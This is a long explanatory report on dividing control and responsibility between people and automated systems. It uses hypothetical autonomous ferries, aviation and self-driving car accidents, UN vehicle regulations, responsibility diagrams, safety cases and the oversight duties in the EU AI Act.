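On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed. Automatic thrust control also disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against stalling. The captain was on a rest break, so two co-pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand at high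 altitude, at night, with no advance warning.

One co-pilot immediately said that he had the controls, so the handover included explicit acceptance, but the crew got no clear reason for it. The BEA noted that the computers had identified the inconsistent airspeeds, but the cockpit displays did not show this clearly. The pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the system treated its data as invalid. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which made the correct action seem wrong. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

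The co-pilots also lost track of who was flying. One took control, and the other took it back almost immediately without saying so. This happened between two trained people sitting side by side, so a company shouldn't rely on informal handovers between a supervisor and a distant ferry.

The autopilot could hardly have stayed connected without reliable speed readings. But for most of a minute, the safest response was to hold the aircraft's attitude and engine thrust steady until the readings came back. A design that did this automatically while explaining the problem would have given the crew time to understand it, though engineers would first have had to show that it was safe when several instruments failed at once.

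### If nobody takes over

The best minimum-risk action is often to go back into the operating domain. An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can rise. A car in a snowstorm can't change the weather, so it needs another plan, such as stopping somewhere safe. Hawkins and colleagues also describe the safe modes of satellites, which may lose contact with the ground for long periods. In safe mode, a satellite turns its solar panels towards the sun and its antenna towards the earth, then waits for commands.

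If fog reaches all 12 ferries in the hypothetical fleet at once, the three supervisors can take over only three of them. Unless the company has prepared an instruction for the whole fleet, the other nine will have to carry out their minimum-risk action by themselves. If that action takes too long, some ferries will finish it outside their operating domain, so the company must test it in worse visibility than the ferries are normally allowed to sail in.

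*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a way to report such tests. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in cars' electronics, takes into account how likely a driver is to keep control after a fault. If there is no driver, the paper replaces this with *transferability*, the vehicle's ability to switch to a fallback and reach a safe state in time without creating new hazards. It writes transferability as

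T = 𝒯(o, f, s, m, τ)

where o is the part of the operating domain, f the kind of fault, s the surrounding scene, m the kind of manoeuvre and τ the time available before the fault becomes dangerous. A success rate counts as evidence only for the conditions in which engineers measured it. If a ferry stops safely 99 times out of 100 in calm water, nobody knows how often it would do so in a strong current with a failed camera. The paper also asks engineers to record where the vehicle stopped. This matters on the water too, since a ferry can stop perfectly in front of a tanker.

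Somebody then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the engineers who usually make this judgment aren't the people who bear the risk, and they ask developers to document and communicate the basis for it. The people at risk from the ferries include kayakers who never agreed to that risk.

### The UN's rules for cars

Regulators have written much of this sequence into rules for cars. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its own speed on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited the speed to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

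The car issues a *transition demand* to signal that the driver must take over. It must then shut down anything on its built-in displays that is unrelated to driving, such as a film. It also operates the wipers, demisters and lights that the driver needs to resume control. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

The regulation distinguishes planned events, such as the driver's motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks or a load falling from a truck. For a planned event, the demand to take over must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, it comes when the car detects the problem. The driver has at least 10 seconds before the car begins its stopping manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in that time. A driver may take over in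 time and still drive badly for a while, because steadying the steering can take about 35 seconds.

Newer rules cover automated driving more generally. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The regulations consist of two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185, which would let countries recognise one another's approvals, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on July 30, and it will be adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The other text, a global technical regulation, applies in a country only once that country puts it into its own rules. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator,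 explains that a country can decline to do so if it gives a written reason.

According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the new rules separate features that need a *fallback user*, a person who resumes control on request, from features that don't. If a feature needs one, the car must check that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the rules' term for the result of a minimum-risk action.

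Working groups are still settling what that condition should look like. Under the guidance proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights flashing, but the guidance doesn't specify how it gets there. In April, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed clarifying that cars without a fallback user are not held to a lower standard than cars with one, and that both should aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules.

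In a meeting report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a co-chair of the drafting group said that the new rules rely more on safety cases and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. This suits handovers, since no single time limit fits every car and road, but a manufacturer's argument for its own limit needs sceptical review. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that safety cases without independent assessment could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The organisation also wants crash reports to include whether the car was outside its domain, had asked a person to intervene or had begun a minimum-risk action, together with data on miles driven. A regulator could use those figures to see how often crashes follow a failed handover.

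### Giving control back

When a person hands control to a machine, the person chooses the moment, but the machine should still check that it is inside its domain, that its sensors work and that it isn't taking over in the middle of a manoeuvre it can't complete. It must also be able to refuse. If a ferry supervisor presses "resume" and turns to another screen, but the ferry has declined because a camera lens is dirty, nobody is steering. The supervisor should therefore keep control until the ferry confirms that it has taken over, just as the ferry keeps control until the supervisor confirms a transfer in the other direction. The ferry shouldn't take control back by itself just because the weather has improved, since the supervisor may be halfway through a turn.

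A brief intervention can also leave people unsure who is in control. In the UN's lane-keeping regulation, a *system override* occurs when a driver's input takes priority over the system while the system is still active. A driver who nudges the wheel may think this has switched the system off, or may let go and expect the car to keep steering itself. The display therefore has to show whether the system is still active.

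An *unsafe override* happens when the machine is behaving correctly and a person who misunderstands it takes over. Suppose a ferry slows in clear water because its radar has detected a kayak behind a moored yacht. The supervisor's camera shows only the yacht, so the supervisor speeds the ferry up. The supervisor lacked information, so more authority or faster reactions wouldn't have helped. The ferry could mark the kayak on the supervisor's screen and, if the supervisor still wants to go faster, limit the speed until the hidden area comes into view. Hawkins and colleagues caution that operators may find it inherently difficult to interpret a machine's decisions as it makes them, so an explanation on the screen won't prevent every mistake of this kind.

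### When both act at once

The company also needs a rule for conflicting commands. Adding the commands together is usually a bad rule. On the A330, if both pilots move their sidesticks without either taking priority, the aircraft adds the two inputs, so one pilot's "up" can cancel the other's "down". Letting the latest command win can lead the two sides to keep overriding each other. The company's rule for departing in fog, which lets either party hold the ferry at its berth, works because staying there is safe. That rule doesn't help when stopping and continuing are both dangerous.

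Cars already override drivers in narrow circumstances. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) describes how anti-lock brakes and stability control override the driver's braking when the car becomes unstable. The override is meant to help the driver keep control, and few drivers would object, since they don't want the car to skid.

Automatic emergency braking goes further, because it can stop a car that the driver meant to keep moving. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* defines a warning phase directly before the emergency braking phase, which begins when the system demands a deceleration of at least 4 m/s². Many systems also stop braking if the driver shows a clear intention by pressing the accelerator hard, so they mostly overrule drivers who have done nothing.

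Under UN Regulation 157, the driver can override lane keeping at any time, but the car may reduce or suppress the effect of driver input that would create an imminent risk of collision. The regulation defines that risk as one the car can't avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². A car braking at that rate from 130 km/h needs about 130 metres to stop, so at that speed the exception applies to a stationary obstacle only within roughly that distance.

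Assisted driving is moving towards letting the car act first. Rule changes that a UN working party endorsed in January allow cars to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, criticises this shift in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The driver is supposed to supervise throughout, so there is no handover, but a driver who disagrees now has to interrupt a manoeuvre that is already under way, possibly with a car alongside.

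### Should a person always have the final say?

The best reason to let a person overrule the machine is that the machine may be wrong in a way it can't detect. The pilots of the 737 MAX needed to overrule software that was acting on readings from a faulty sensor. A person may also know something the designers never considered. A fault in one version of the software can affect a whole fleet at once, while the fleet's supervisors are unlikely to all make the same mistake. It also seems unfair to hold a ship's master responsible for a ship they can't command.

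People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems coordinated to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who didn't know this, told the first crew to descend. They obeyed him, the aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died. International rules now tell pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system if it conflicts with a controller. Pilots still fly the aircraft, but the rules settle in advance which instruction they should follow, because there is no time to work it out in the moment.

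Numbers can help to decide individual cases. Suppose that the invented ferries make 1,000 automatic stops, of which 900 are necessary and 100 are not. Supervisors cancel 80 of the unnecessary stops and, by mistake, 9 of the necessary ones. They therefore make about nine correct cancellations for each mistaken one, so the power to cancel does more harm than good if a mistaken cancellation is, on average, more than about nine times as harmful as an unnecessary stop. If an unnecessary stop delays passengers by a minute and a mistaken cancellation may kill a kayaker, supervisors shouldn't have that power. In a shipping channel, where an unnecessary stop may itself be deadly, perhaps they should.

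"Final say" can also refer to decisions on different timescales. A supervisor who can't cancel a stop two seconds before a collision can still decide whether the ferry sails that morning, and the company's managers can withdraw the whole fleet. People have the time and information to make those decisions well. For the last few seconds, the company could let supervisors replace an automatic stop with another manoeuvre that the ferry has checked, such as a slow turn into open water, but not cancel the stop outright.

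## Writing the division down

The invented ferry company has now settled who judges the fog, how long a supervisor has to answer an alert and what a ferry does if nobody answers. But those choices are scattered across design documents, drill reports and the memories of the people who made them. A new supervisor or an accident investigator needs to find them in one place. Writing them down can also reveal tasks that nobody has been assigned.

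### Actors, occurrences and resources

Ryan and colleagues propose drawing the division as a diagram in which every statement has the form

Actor(A) is responsible for Occurrence(O)

An actor is a person, an institution or an AI system. An occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission, and an asterisk marks those that belong to an AI system. Each link is labelled with the sense of "responsible" that applies, so that nobody mistakes a task for grounds for blame. Before an accident, most links are tasks, legal duties or moral obligations.

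The diagram also contains *resources*, things that one actor produces and another relies on, such as a warning, a data set or a software library. Other links show who uses a resource, who is subordinate to whom and who acts in place of someone else. The ferry company's inventory of decisions shows that a supervisor judges the fog. By including resources, a diagram can also trace the supervisor's visibility reading back to a sensor on shore, the technician who calibrates it and the firm that wrote its software.

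A team that includes engineers, users, safety specialists and lawyers builds the diagram in five steps:

1. List the people, institutions and AI systems that operate or develop the system.
2. List what they do and use in operation, including status displays and legal duties.
3. Work back from these to the development tasks and resources that they depend on.
4. Label each link with its type and draw the diagram.
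5. Look for faults with a set of prompts, judge how each fault would affect safety, and add or reassign tasks.

The prompts resemble those that chemical engineers use to find hazards in a plant. For the foggy departure, they might produce these questions:

| Prompt | Question |
|---|---|
| Missing | Does anyone clean and calibrate the visibility sensor on shore? |
| Misassigned | Can the person who approves departures see the shore radar? |
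| Overloaded | Can one supervisor judge departures for 12 ferries at once? |
| Duplicated or conflicting | If a supervisor and a shift manager can both approve, does each assume that the other has checked? |
| Early, late or out of order | Does the supervisor see the ferry's advice before forming a view? |
| Insufficient | Does a sensor at one end of the harbour reveal fog at the other? |
| Incorrect | Could the supervisor be looking at the reading for the wrong berth? |

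The prompts help only if someone on the team knows enough to answer them. Ryan and colleagues also accept that nobody can document every decision that affects safety, so the team has to choose how far back to document them.

### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car run by Uber Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) hit and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber ATG's own automated driving system, and a safety driver was aboard to take over in an emergency. Ryan and colleagues base their diagram of the crash largely on the NTSB's accident report, which found that the software failed to classify the pedestrian consistently. Each time the classification changed, the system lost its information about the pedestrian's path, so it couldn't predict the collision properly and its warning came late. The driver was distracted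 at the time.

| Task | Who had it | What went wrong | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the road and intervene | Safety driver | Insufficient attention, late intervention | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Warn of a collision | Automated driving system | Late | None, since a machine is not a legal person |
| Check that the driver is attentive | Uber ATG | Insufficient | Not tested in court |
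| Analyse the risks of an experimental car | Uber ATG | Insufficient | Not tested in court |
| Provide automatic braking | Uber ATG | Deactivated | Not tested in court |
| Maintain a culture that puts safety first | Uber ATG | Insufficient | Not tested in court |
| Oversee automated vehicles | State and federal authorities | Insufficient | None |

In 2019, prosecutors said Uber ATG was not criminally liable. The company settled the family's civil claim without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed chance to test who is liable when such systems cause harm. The driver pleaded guilty in 2023.

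Failures in other tasks made the driver's seemingly simple task harder. Weak risk analysis contributed to a driving system that gave its warning late. An earlier warning could have compensated for some of the driver's inattention by leaving more time to act, and could have let the car avoid the collision by itself. Uber ATG also underestimated how much people relax when automation usually works, and did too little to check whether its drivers were watching. This left the driver as the last safeguard, doing a monitoring job that people do badly over long periods. Ryan and colleagues label the driver's monitoring "insufficient", but "overloaded" would fit as well. The driver's distraction still mattered, but replacing the driver with a more conscientious one would have left most of the faults in place.

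One of their moral judgements is less convincing. They hold Uber ATG morally responsible for its poor safety culture, but give it only a causal link to the poor risk analysis, because the analysis may not have been fully voluntary. Staff were under pressure to deliver and felt discouraged from raising concerns. That pressure may excuse an engineer, but it hardly excuses the company that applied it. The problem arises because public documents don't name the individuals, so a single box labelled "Uber ATG" stands for both managers and staff. A company drawing its own diagram can give each group its own box.

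### A diagram drawn before any accident

Weak links in a diagram are easier to find after a crash has revealed them, so Ryan and colleagues also apply the method to a system they are still developing, which helps doctors treat people with type 2 diabetes. The system uses recent test results to predict whether a patient's risk of a related condition or an event such as a heart attack in the next six months is high or low. The doctor can disregard the prediction, and the system shows which facts about the patient most influenced it.

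The diagram also covers work done outside the consulting room. The developers trained the system on patient records that staff at different clinics had entered over many years. Applying the prompt "insufficient" to that work suggests that values may be missing and that some groups may have too few records. The system might then perform poorly for those groups, and a doctor might choose the wrong treatment. The team therefore gave the developers the new task of assessing the quality of the data and compensating for gaps where they can. They did the same for the software tools, since a bug in a general-purpose library could reach the clinic unnoticed. The diagram also includes a box for good practice in developing medical AI, but nobody is assigned to write it because there was no established guidance.

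Five of the seven problems in the published extract of the analysis have remedies that are largely the doctor's responsibility, such as talking to the patient, following their progress and putting clinical expertise first. A tool meant to help the doctor has therefore created extra work and risk. Ryan and colleagues worry that doctors could become "liability sinks", people who take the blame for outputs they didn't create.

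The extract also contains a circular remedy. For four of the seven problems, the remedy relies partly on the system's explanations to help the doctor spot a bad prediction, but another of the seven is that those explanations may offer little insight. A list of remedies can look complete until someone checks whether each one works. The ferry company could check its own list by counting how many remedies amount to the supervisor noticing the problem.

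### Putting the record into a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hawkins and colleagues lay it out as a tree. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Below it are claims about operation inside and outside the operating domain, and these divide further until each rests on evidence such as a test report. Where the argument depends on something that could be incomplete, such as a list of hazardous scenarios, the developers add a separate argument for trusting it.

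Ryan and colleagues leave fitting their diagrams into a safety case to future work, but the connection is fairly clear. Suppose the ferry company claims that its supervisors will refuse most unsafe departures in fog. That claim depends on the shore sensor, so it also depends on somebody calibrating the sensor. If the diagram shows that nobody does, an assessor can find every claim that relies on the sensor and ask for a fix.

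The guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, known as SACE, also calls for a document setting out which risks each stakeholder is prepared to hold and manage. These decisions can change the design. For example, if the harbour authority accepts ferries stopping near the berths but not in the shipping channel, the ferries need a minimum-risk action that takes them out of the channel before they stop. If the company accepts more cancelled sailings, it can choose a stricter visibility limit. The document should also name whoever accepted a risk on the kayakers' behalf.

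There is no agreed level of risk for these people to accept. Hawkins and colleagues describe a UK Law Commission consultation on how safe a self-driving car should be, in which no option won a majority. The options were as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, and safer than the average driver.

### One page for each decision

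For everyday use, supervisors and managers need something shorter than a safety case. The template below uses one page per decision and is filled in for the invented ferries' departures in fog.

A ferry requests a handover when its visibility reading falls to 600 metres, so there is no point in letting it leave below that. In fog as bad as the worst on record, visibility could fall by 400 metres during a 10-minute crossing. A ferry that leaves with a reading above 1,000 metres should therefore arrive before it needs a handover, so it can leave without anyone's approval. Between 600 and 1,000 metres, somebody has to judge whether the fog is likely to thicken.

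| Field | What to write | Entry for departures in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | One question with a yes or no answer | May this ferry leave its berth now? |
| Conditions | Measurable limits, and what happens beyond them | Lowest visibility reading is 600 to 1,000 metres. Above this, the ferry may leave without asking. Below it, no ferry leaves |
| Who decides | A role, and how to find out who held it at a given moment | The supervisor whose name is beside the ferry on the screen |
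| Who may override | Every person or machine that can, and in which direction | The ferry or the shift manager may hold the ferry. Neither may order it to leave |
| Information | What the decider sees, and which parts don't come from the machine | Shore visibility sensor, shore radar and forecast. The ferry's assessment appears after the supervisor enters a judgement |
| Time available | Time available and measured time needed | No deadline, since the ferry can wait |
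| Fallback | What happens if nobody decides or equipment fails | The ferry stays at its berth |
| Evidence | Tests of this decision, including cases where the machine is wrong | In a simulator, supervisors judging from shore instruments wrongly cleared 1 unsafe departure in 10 |
| Named owner | Someone with the power to change the arrangement | A. Berg, operations manager |
| Software version | Every version to which the evidence applies | Ferry 4.2, shore display 2.7 |
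| Review date | A date, and events that bring it forward | 1 March 2027, or sooner after an update or a near miss |

The owner and the decider should be different people. The supervisor who decides is responsible for each judgement, and the owner is responsible for whether it is reasonable to ask a supervisor to make it. If three ferry crews ask to leave at once and the supervisor can't keep up, only the owner can change the rota.

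An error rate of one in 10 is much more useful in the evidence field than training certificates, which only show that supervisors attended a course. Companies will be tempted to use the certificates because the error rate is less comfortable to write down. If a company also quotes the combined figure of one in 100 for ferry and supervisor, it should note beside the figure that it assumes the two make mistakes independently, so that readers don't take it for a measurement.

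### What EU law requires

EU law will require parts of such a record for some systems. The AI Act distinguishes *providers*, which develop an AI system or have one developed and supply it under their own name, from *deployers*, which use it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the full definitions. If the invented company bought its navigation system, the supplier would be the provider and the company the deployer. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, five articles matter most.

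| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Write technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's requirements |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system to log events automatically |
| 13 | Provider | Supply clear and complete instructions for use |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign capable overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs |

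Article 12 requires that the system can log events throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains that the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu says that the information for deployers should cover human oversight, including help with interpreting the system's outputs.

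Under Article 14, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. This is the same precaution as requiring two people to agree before a robotaxi passes a possible school bus.

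The European Commission's *Article 26* requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", but it doesn't mention time. A ferry supervisor with 17.5 seconds to prevent a collision could have all of these and still fail, although a company could reasonably count enough time as part of the necessary support. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A company that reviews its decisions once a year should keep its logs longer, because half of the year's logs could otherwise be gone before the review.

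None of these duties applies yet, because Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some in employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which cites late technical standards as a main reason for the delay.

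Even in 2028, the five articles won't apply directly to many safety-critical products. The Act divides the other safety laws into two lists, and only a few of the Act's other provisions apply to products covered by the list called Section B. That list includes the laws on cars, civil aviation and marine equipment, and the July regulation added machinery. The EU intends to put comparable requirements into each sector's own rules, and the European Commission must do this for machinery by August 2028. Medical devices remain on the other list, so the full duties could apply to a product like the diabetes predictor. Whether they would apply to the invented ferries depends on which EU law covers the ferries' navigation equipment.

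Systems already on the market before the duties apply will also be exempt unless they are substantially modified, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The July regulation extends this exemption to new units of an existing model if the design stays the same. A company could therefore buy an unchanged model in 2029 without the duties applying to it. If the model is intended for use by a public authority, however, the provider and deployer must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives suppliers some reason to leave an old design unchanged, even if a change would make it safer.

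Two draft standards may eventually help companies decide what counts as adequate oversight. The European draft, prEN 18229-3, contains requirements and guidance on human oversight for organisations that supply AI systems in any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the British standards body released it for comment on 30 July 2026. An international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, offers only guidance, and BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42105 Information technology* (2025) lists it as a draft for comment from November 2025. A company can take ideas from either draft but shouldn't yet cite it as proof of compliance. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, also has a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14, based on the Act as it stood in June 2024.

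### Paperwork that moves the blame

A company could fill in every field and comply with every article while changing nothing in its shore centre except who gets blamed. The Tempe crash supports this objection. Uber ATG had clearly assigned the driver's task and trained the driver to disengage the system and avoid a collision. A clearer record of that duty might have helped a prosecutor, but it wouldn't have produced an earlier warning.

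Ryan and colleagues want the record to protect people in the driver's position by also setting out the tasks of engineers and managers. It could, but they also expect it to protect engineers and managers who can show they did their work diligently. Since the company usually writes the record, it might document a thorough risk assessment, list "supervisor intervenes" as the remedy and appear careful, however little time the supervisor has to act. Expert and peer review have supported the method so far, and the diabetes analysis did uncover missing tasks. But Ryan and colleagues don't compare companies that use such diagrams with those that don't, so it is unknown whether the diagrams prevent accidents or make blame fairer.

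*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar criticism of the law. It argues that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses the known weaknesses of human oversight, such as people's tendency to miss the failures of a system they trust. The claim that Article 14 doesn't acknowledge these weaknesses goes too far, because the article names automation bias. The post has a stronger case that the article doesn't seriously address them. Article 14 asks providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but awareness alone may not stop a supervisor from approving the ferry's advice at a glance.

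Ordinary logs may not reveal the problem either. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, times and errors miss many of the failures that matter, including unclear roles and oversight that people don't really exercise. On the ferries, a log entry reading "approved, 07:42" would be the same whether the supervisor had studied the radar for a minute or hadn't opened it.

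The company can make the record harder to fake by logging the behaviour it describes. Suppose the logs for one winter show that supervisors entered their judgement on 60 of 200 departures in fog without opening the shore radar. The entry for that decision is then wrong about the information supervisors use. The owner has to find out why, and either change the working arrangements or stop claiming the radar as a safeguard. Supervisors will explain what happened only in what safety specialists call a *just culture*, where they can do so without fear of punishment.

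Supervisors should also be able to refuse an entry that names them. If a supervisor says, "I can't judge 12 ferries at once," the company learns that the task is overloaded and can fix it before the next fog.

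## Giving supervisors an accurate picture of the machine

A supervisor can accept responsibility for a ferry in good faith and still misunderstand what it does. In the invented shore centre, a ferry requests a handover when its visibility reading falls to 600 metres, then keeps sailing for up to 165 seconds while it waits for someone to accept. A supervisor who believes the ferry stops at that reading might finish another task first, using up time that the company set aside for the takeover.

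### Understanding, awareness and trust

This supervisor has a faulty *mental model*, which means a set of working beliefs about what the machine does, when it fails and what it will do next. A mental model is general and applies to every crossing. *Situation awareness* concerns this crossing, now. The American engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. *Trust* is an attitude, roughly a person's willingness to depend on the machine. (Usage varies. Mamessier, Feigh and colleagues (2014), in *Pilot mental models and loss of control*, count a pilot's awareness of the aircraft's current state as part of the mental model, along with knowledge of the autopilot system.)

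Any of these can be right while another is wrong. A supervisor may know that the ferries' visibility readings lag behind the fog, but be busy with another ferry and not have looked at them. That supervisor has a good model but poor awareness. The supervisor who expected the ferry to stop had read the screen correctly and knew what the fog meant, but predicted wrongly because their model was wrong. Endsley's third level depends on the model, so a bad model eventually makes awareness worse too.

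Supervisors can misplace their trust in a machine even when they understand it and know what is happening around it. A supervisor may know that an automated ferry sometimes mistakes a kayak for a wave, see a kayak on the shore camera, and still leave the ferry to deal with it because the ferry has performed well all winter. A supervisor can also trust the ferry the right amount by luck. Someone who relies on it to avoid moored yachts, wrongly believing that a colleague is watching its cameras, may be relying on it about as much as its record justifies.

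Appropriate reliance is therefore a better goal for a company than more trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes it as people being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Asking supervisors how much they trust the ferries won't reveal either problem. In its review of earlier research, *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that features of a task can change how much people rely on an AI without changing the trust they report.

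### What a supervisor needs to know

For the invented ferries, an adequate model covers seven things. The supervisor needs a general rule about each, and also the current fact.

| | In general | Now, for ferry 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach the next berth while keeping set clearances from everything else | Heading for the north berth |
| Mode | Autonomous, under a supervisor's control, or carrying out its minimum-risk action; what causes each change | Autonomous |
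| Inputs | Radar, cameras and a visibility sensor, and which functions use each | One camera lens is dirty |
| Limits | Fit to decide for itself in visibility of 400 metres or more | Reading 640 metres and falling by 40 a minute |
| Typical failures | May mistake a kayak for a wave | A kayaking class is on the water |
| Next action | Asks for a handover at 600 metres | Will ask in about a minute |
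| Control | The ferry keeps control until a supervisor accepts | The ferry has control |

The list leaves out the software's inner workings because a supervisor doesn't need details such as how many layers the kayak detector's neural network has. But companies can easily leave out too much. A supervisor needs to know which sensor feeds which function, because that determines what else goes wrong when a sensor fails, but a company might omit this as an engineering detail.

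In 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed just short of the runway in Amsterdam, killing nine people. The left of its two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, had given a false reading, and the autothrottle reduced engine thrust as if the aircraft were landing. In a human-factors report on the crash, Dekker explains that the crew could have believed a fault in the left altimeter had no consequences, because the autopilot flying the aircraft used the right one. But the left altimeter still supplied height to the autothrottle, and Dekker reports that neither the 737's pilot training nor its documentation mentioned this. He calls the result a "buggy mental model", which the pilots could have had even if they had diligently studied everything Boeing gave them.

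### How models go wrong

According to a definition that Rosenkrans (2008) quotes, *mode confusion* occurs when pilots believe the automation is in a different mode from the one it is in, or when they do not fully understand how it behaves in certain modes. A clearer display can help with a mistaken belief about the current mode, but it does little for a pilot who reads the mode correctly and misunderstands what the automation will do in it.

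Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots' use of automation in the 1990s, wrote about *automation surprises*, in which a machine does something its crew didn't expect. These are more likely when a machine changes modes by itself, because a crew that hasn't pressed a button has no particular reason to check its mode. Functions that nobody has described to the crew are worse still, since the crew doesn't know to check for them.

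People also generalise from easy cases. Suppose the invented ferries wrongly clear one unsafe departure in 10, and a supervisor handles 100 departures in fog, of which five are unsafe. The chance that the ferry judges all five correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so most supervisors would see no mistakes. Many of the others wouldn't notice the mistake, because a ferry that leaves when it shouldn't usually still arrives safely.

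### Asiana 214

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco too high, in good visibility. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) reports that the pilot flying selected a mode called "flight level change speed" to descend faster. The aircraft was below the altitude selected in the autopilot, so it began to climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it doesn't control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

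At 500 feet, the aircraft had just slowed to 137 knots, the correct approach speed. But its engines were idling, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and slow, but didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft no longer could. It hit a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died.

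The NTSB concluded that the pilot had a faulty mental model of the automation, and that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the systems inadequately. It also found that the crew had monitored the airspeed poorly because of expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. A pilot who thinks the autothrottle is maintaining the speed has less reason to watch it. But supervisors who misunderstand a machine can sometimes still catch a problem if they check what it is doing in time. Even a pilot who had never heard of HOLD would have seen the problem by watching the airspeed.

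The other pilots could have caught the mistake, but the pilot flying hadn't called out the mode he selected, and the instructor beside him was probably attending to the flaps at that moment. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an NTSB investigator said the crew's failure to detect the mistake was important for understanding the accident, although the official statement of the cause only implies it.

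The autothrottle's rules were also very hard to remember. If both pilots' flight directors, which display guidance for steering the aircraft, had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have switched to a mode that maintained 137 knots. The instructor loosely followed an informal Asiana practice of turning both off and then turning his own back on, but the two were never off together. A crew can't realistically be expected to work this out during a difficult approach. The NTSB said that a simpler design and better training could both help prevent such errors. If the ferry supervisors keep misunderstanding a mode, the company should consider removing it before writing another training module.

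### The 737 MAX

Boeing's manuals for 737 MAX pilots did not describe the software that contributed to the aircraft's two crashes. The software, called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), moved the stabiliser to lower the nose when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018, a sensor reading that was about 20 degrees too high triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

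KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety agency, describes why Boeing left MCAS out. The system worked in the background without input from the pilots, and Boeing didn't expect them to encounter it in normal flight. Boeing reasoned that if it malfunctioned, they could use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted this reasoning.

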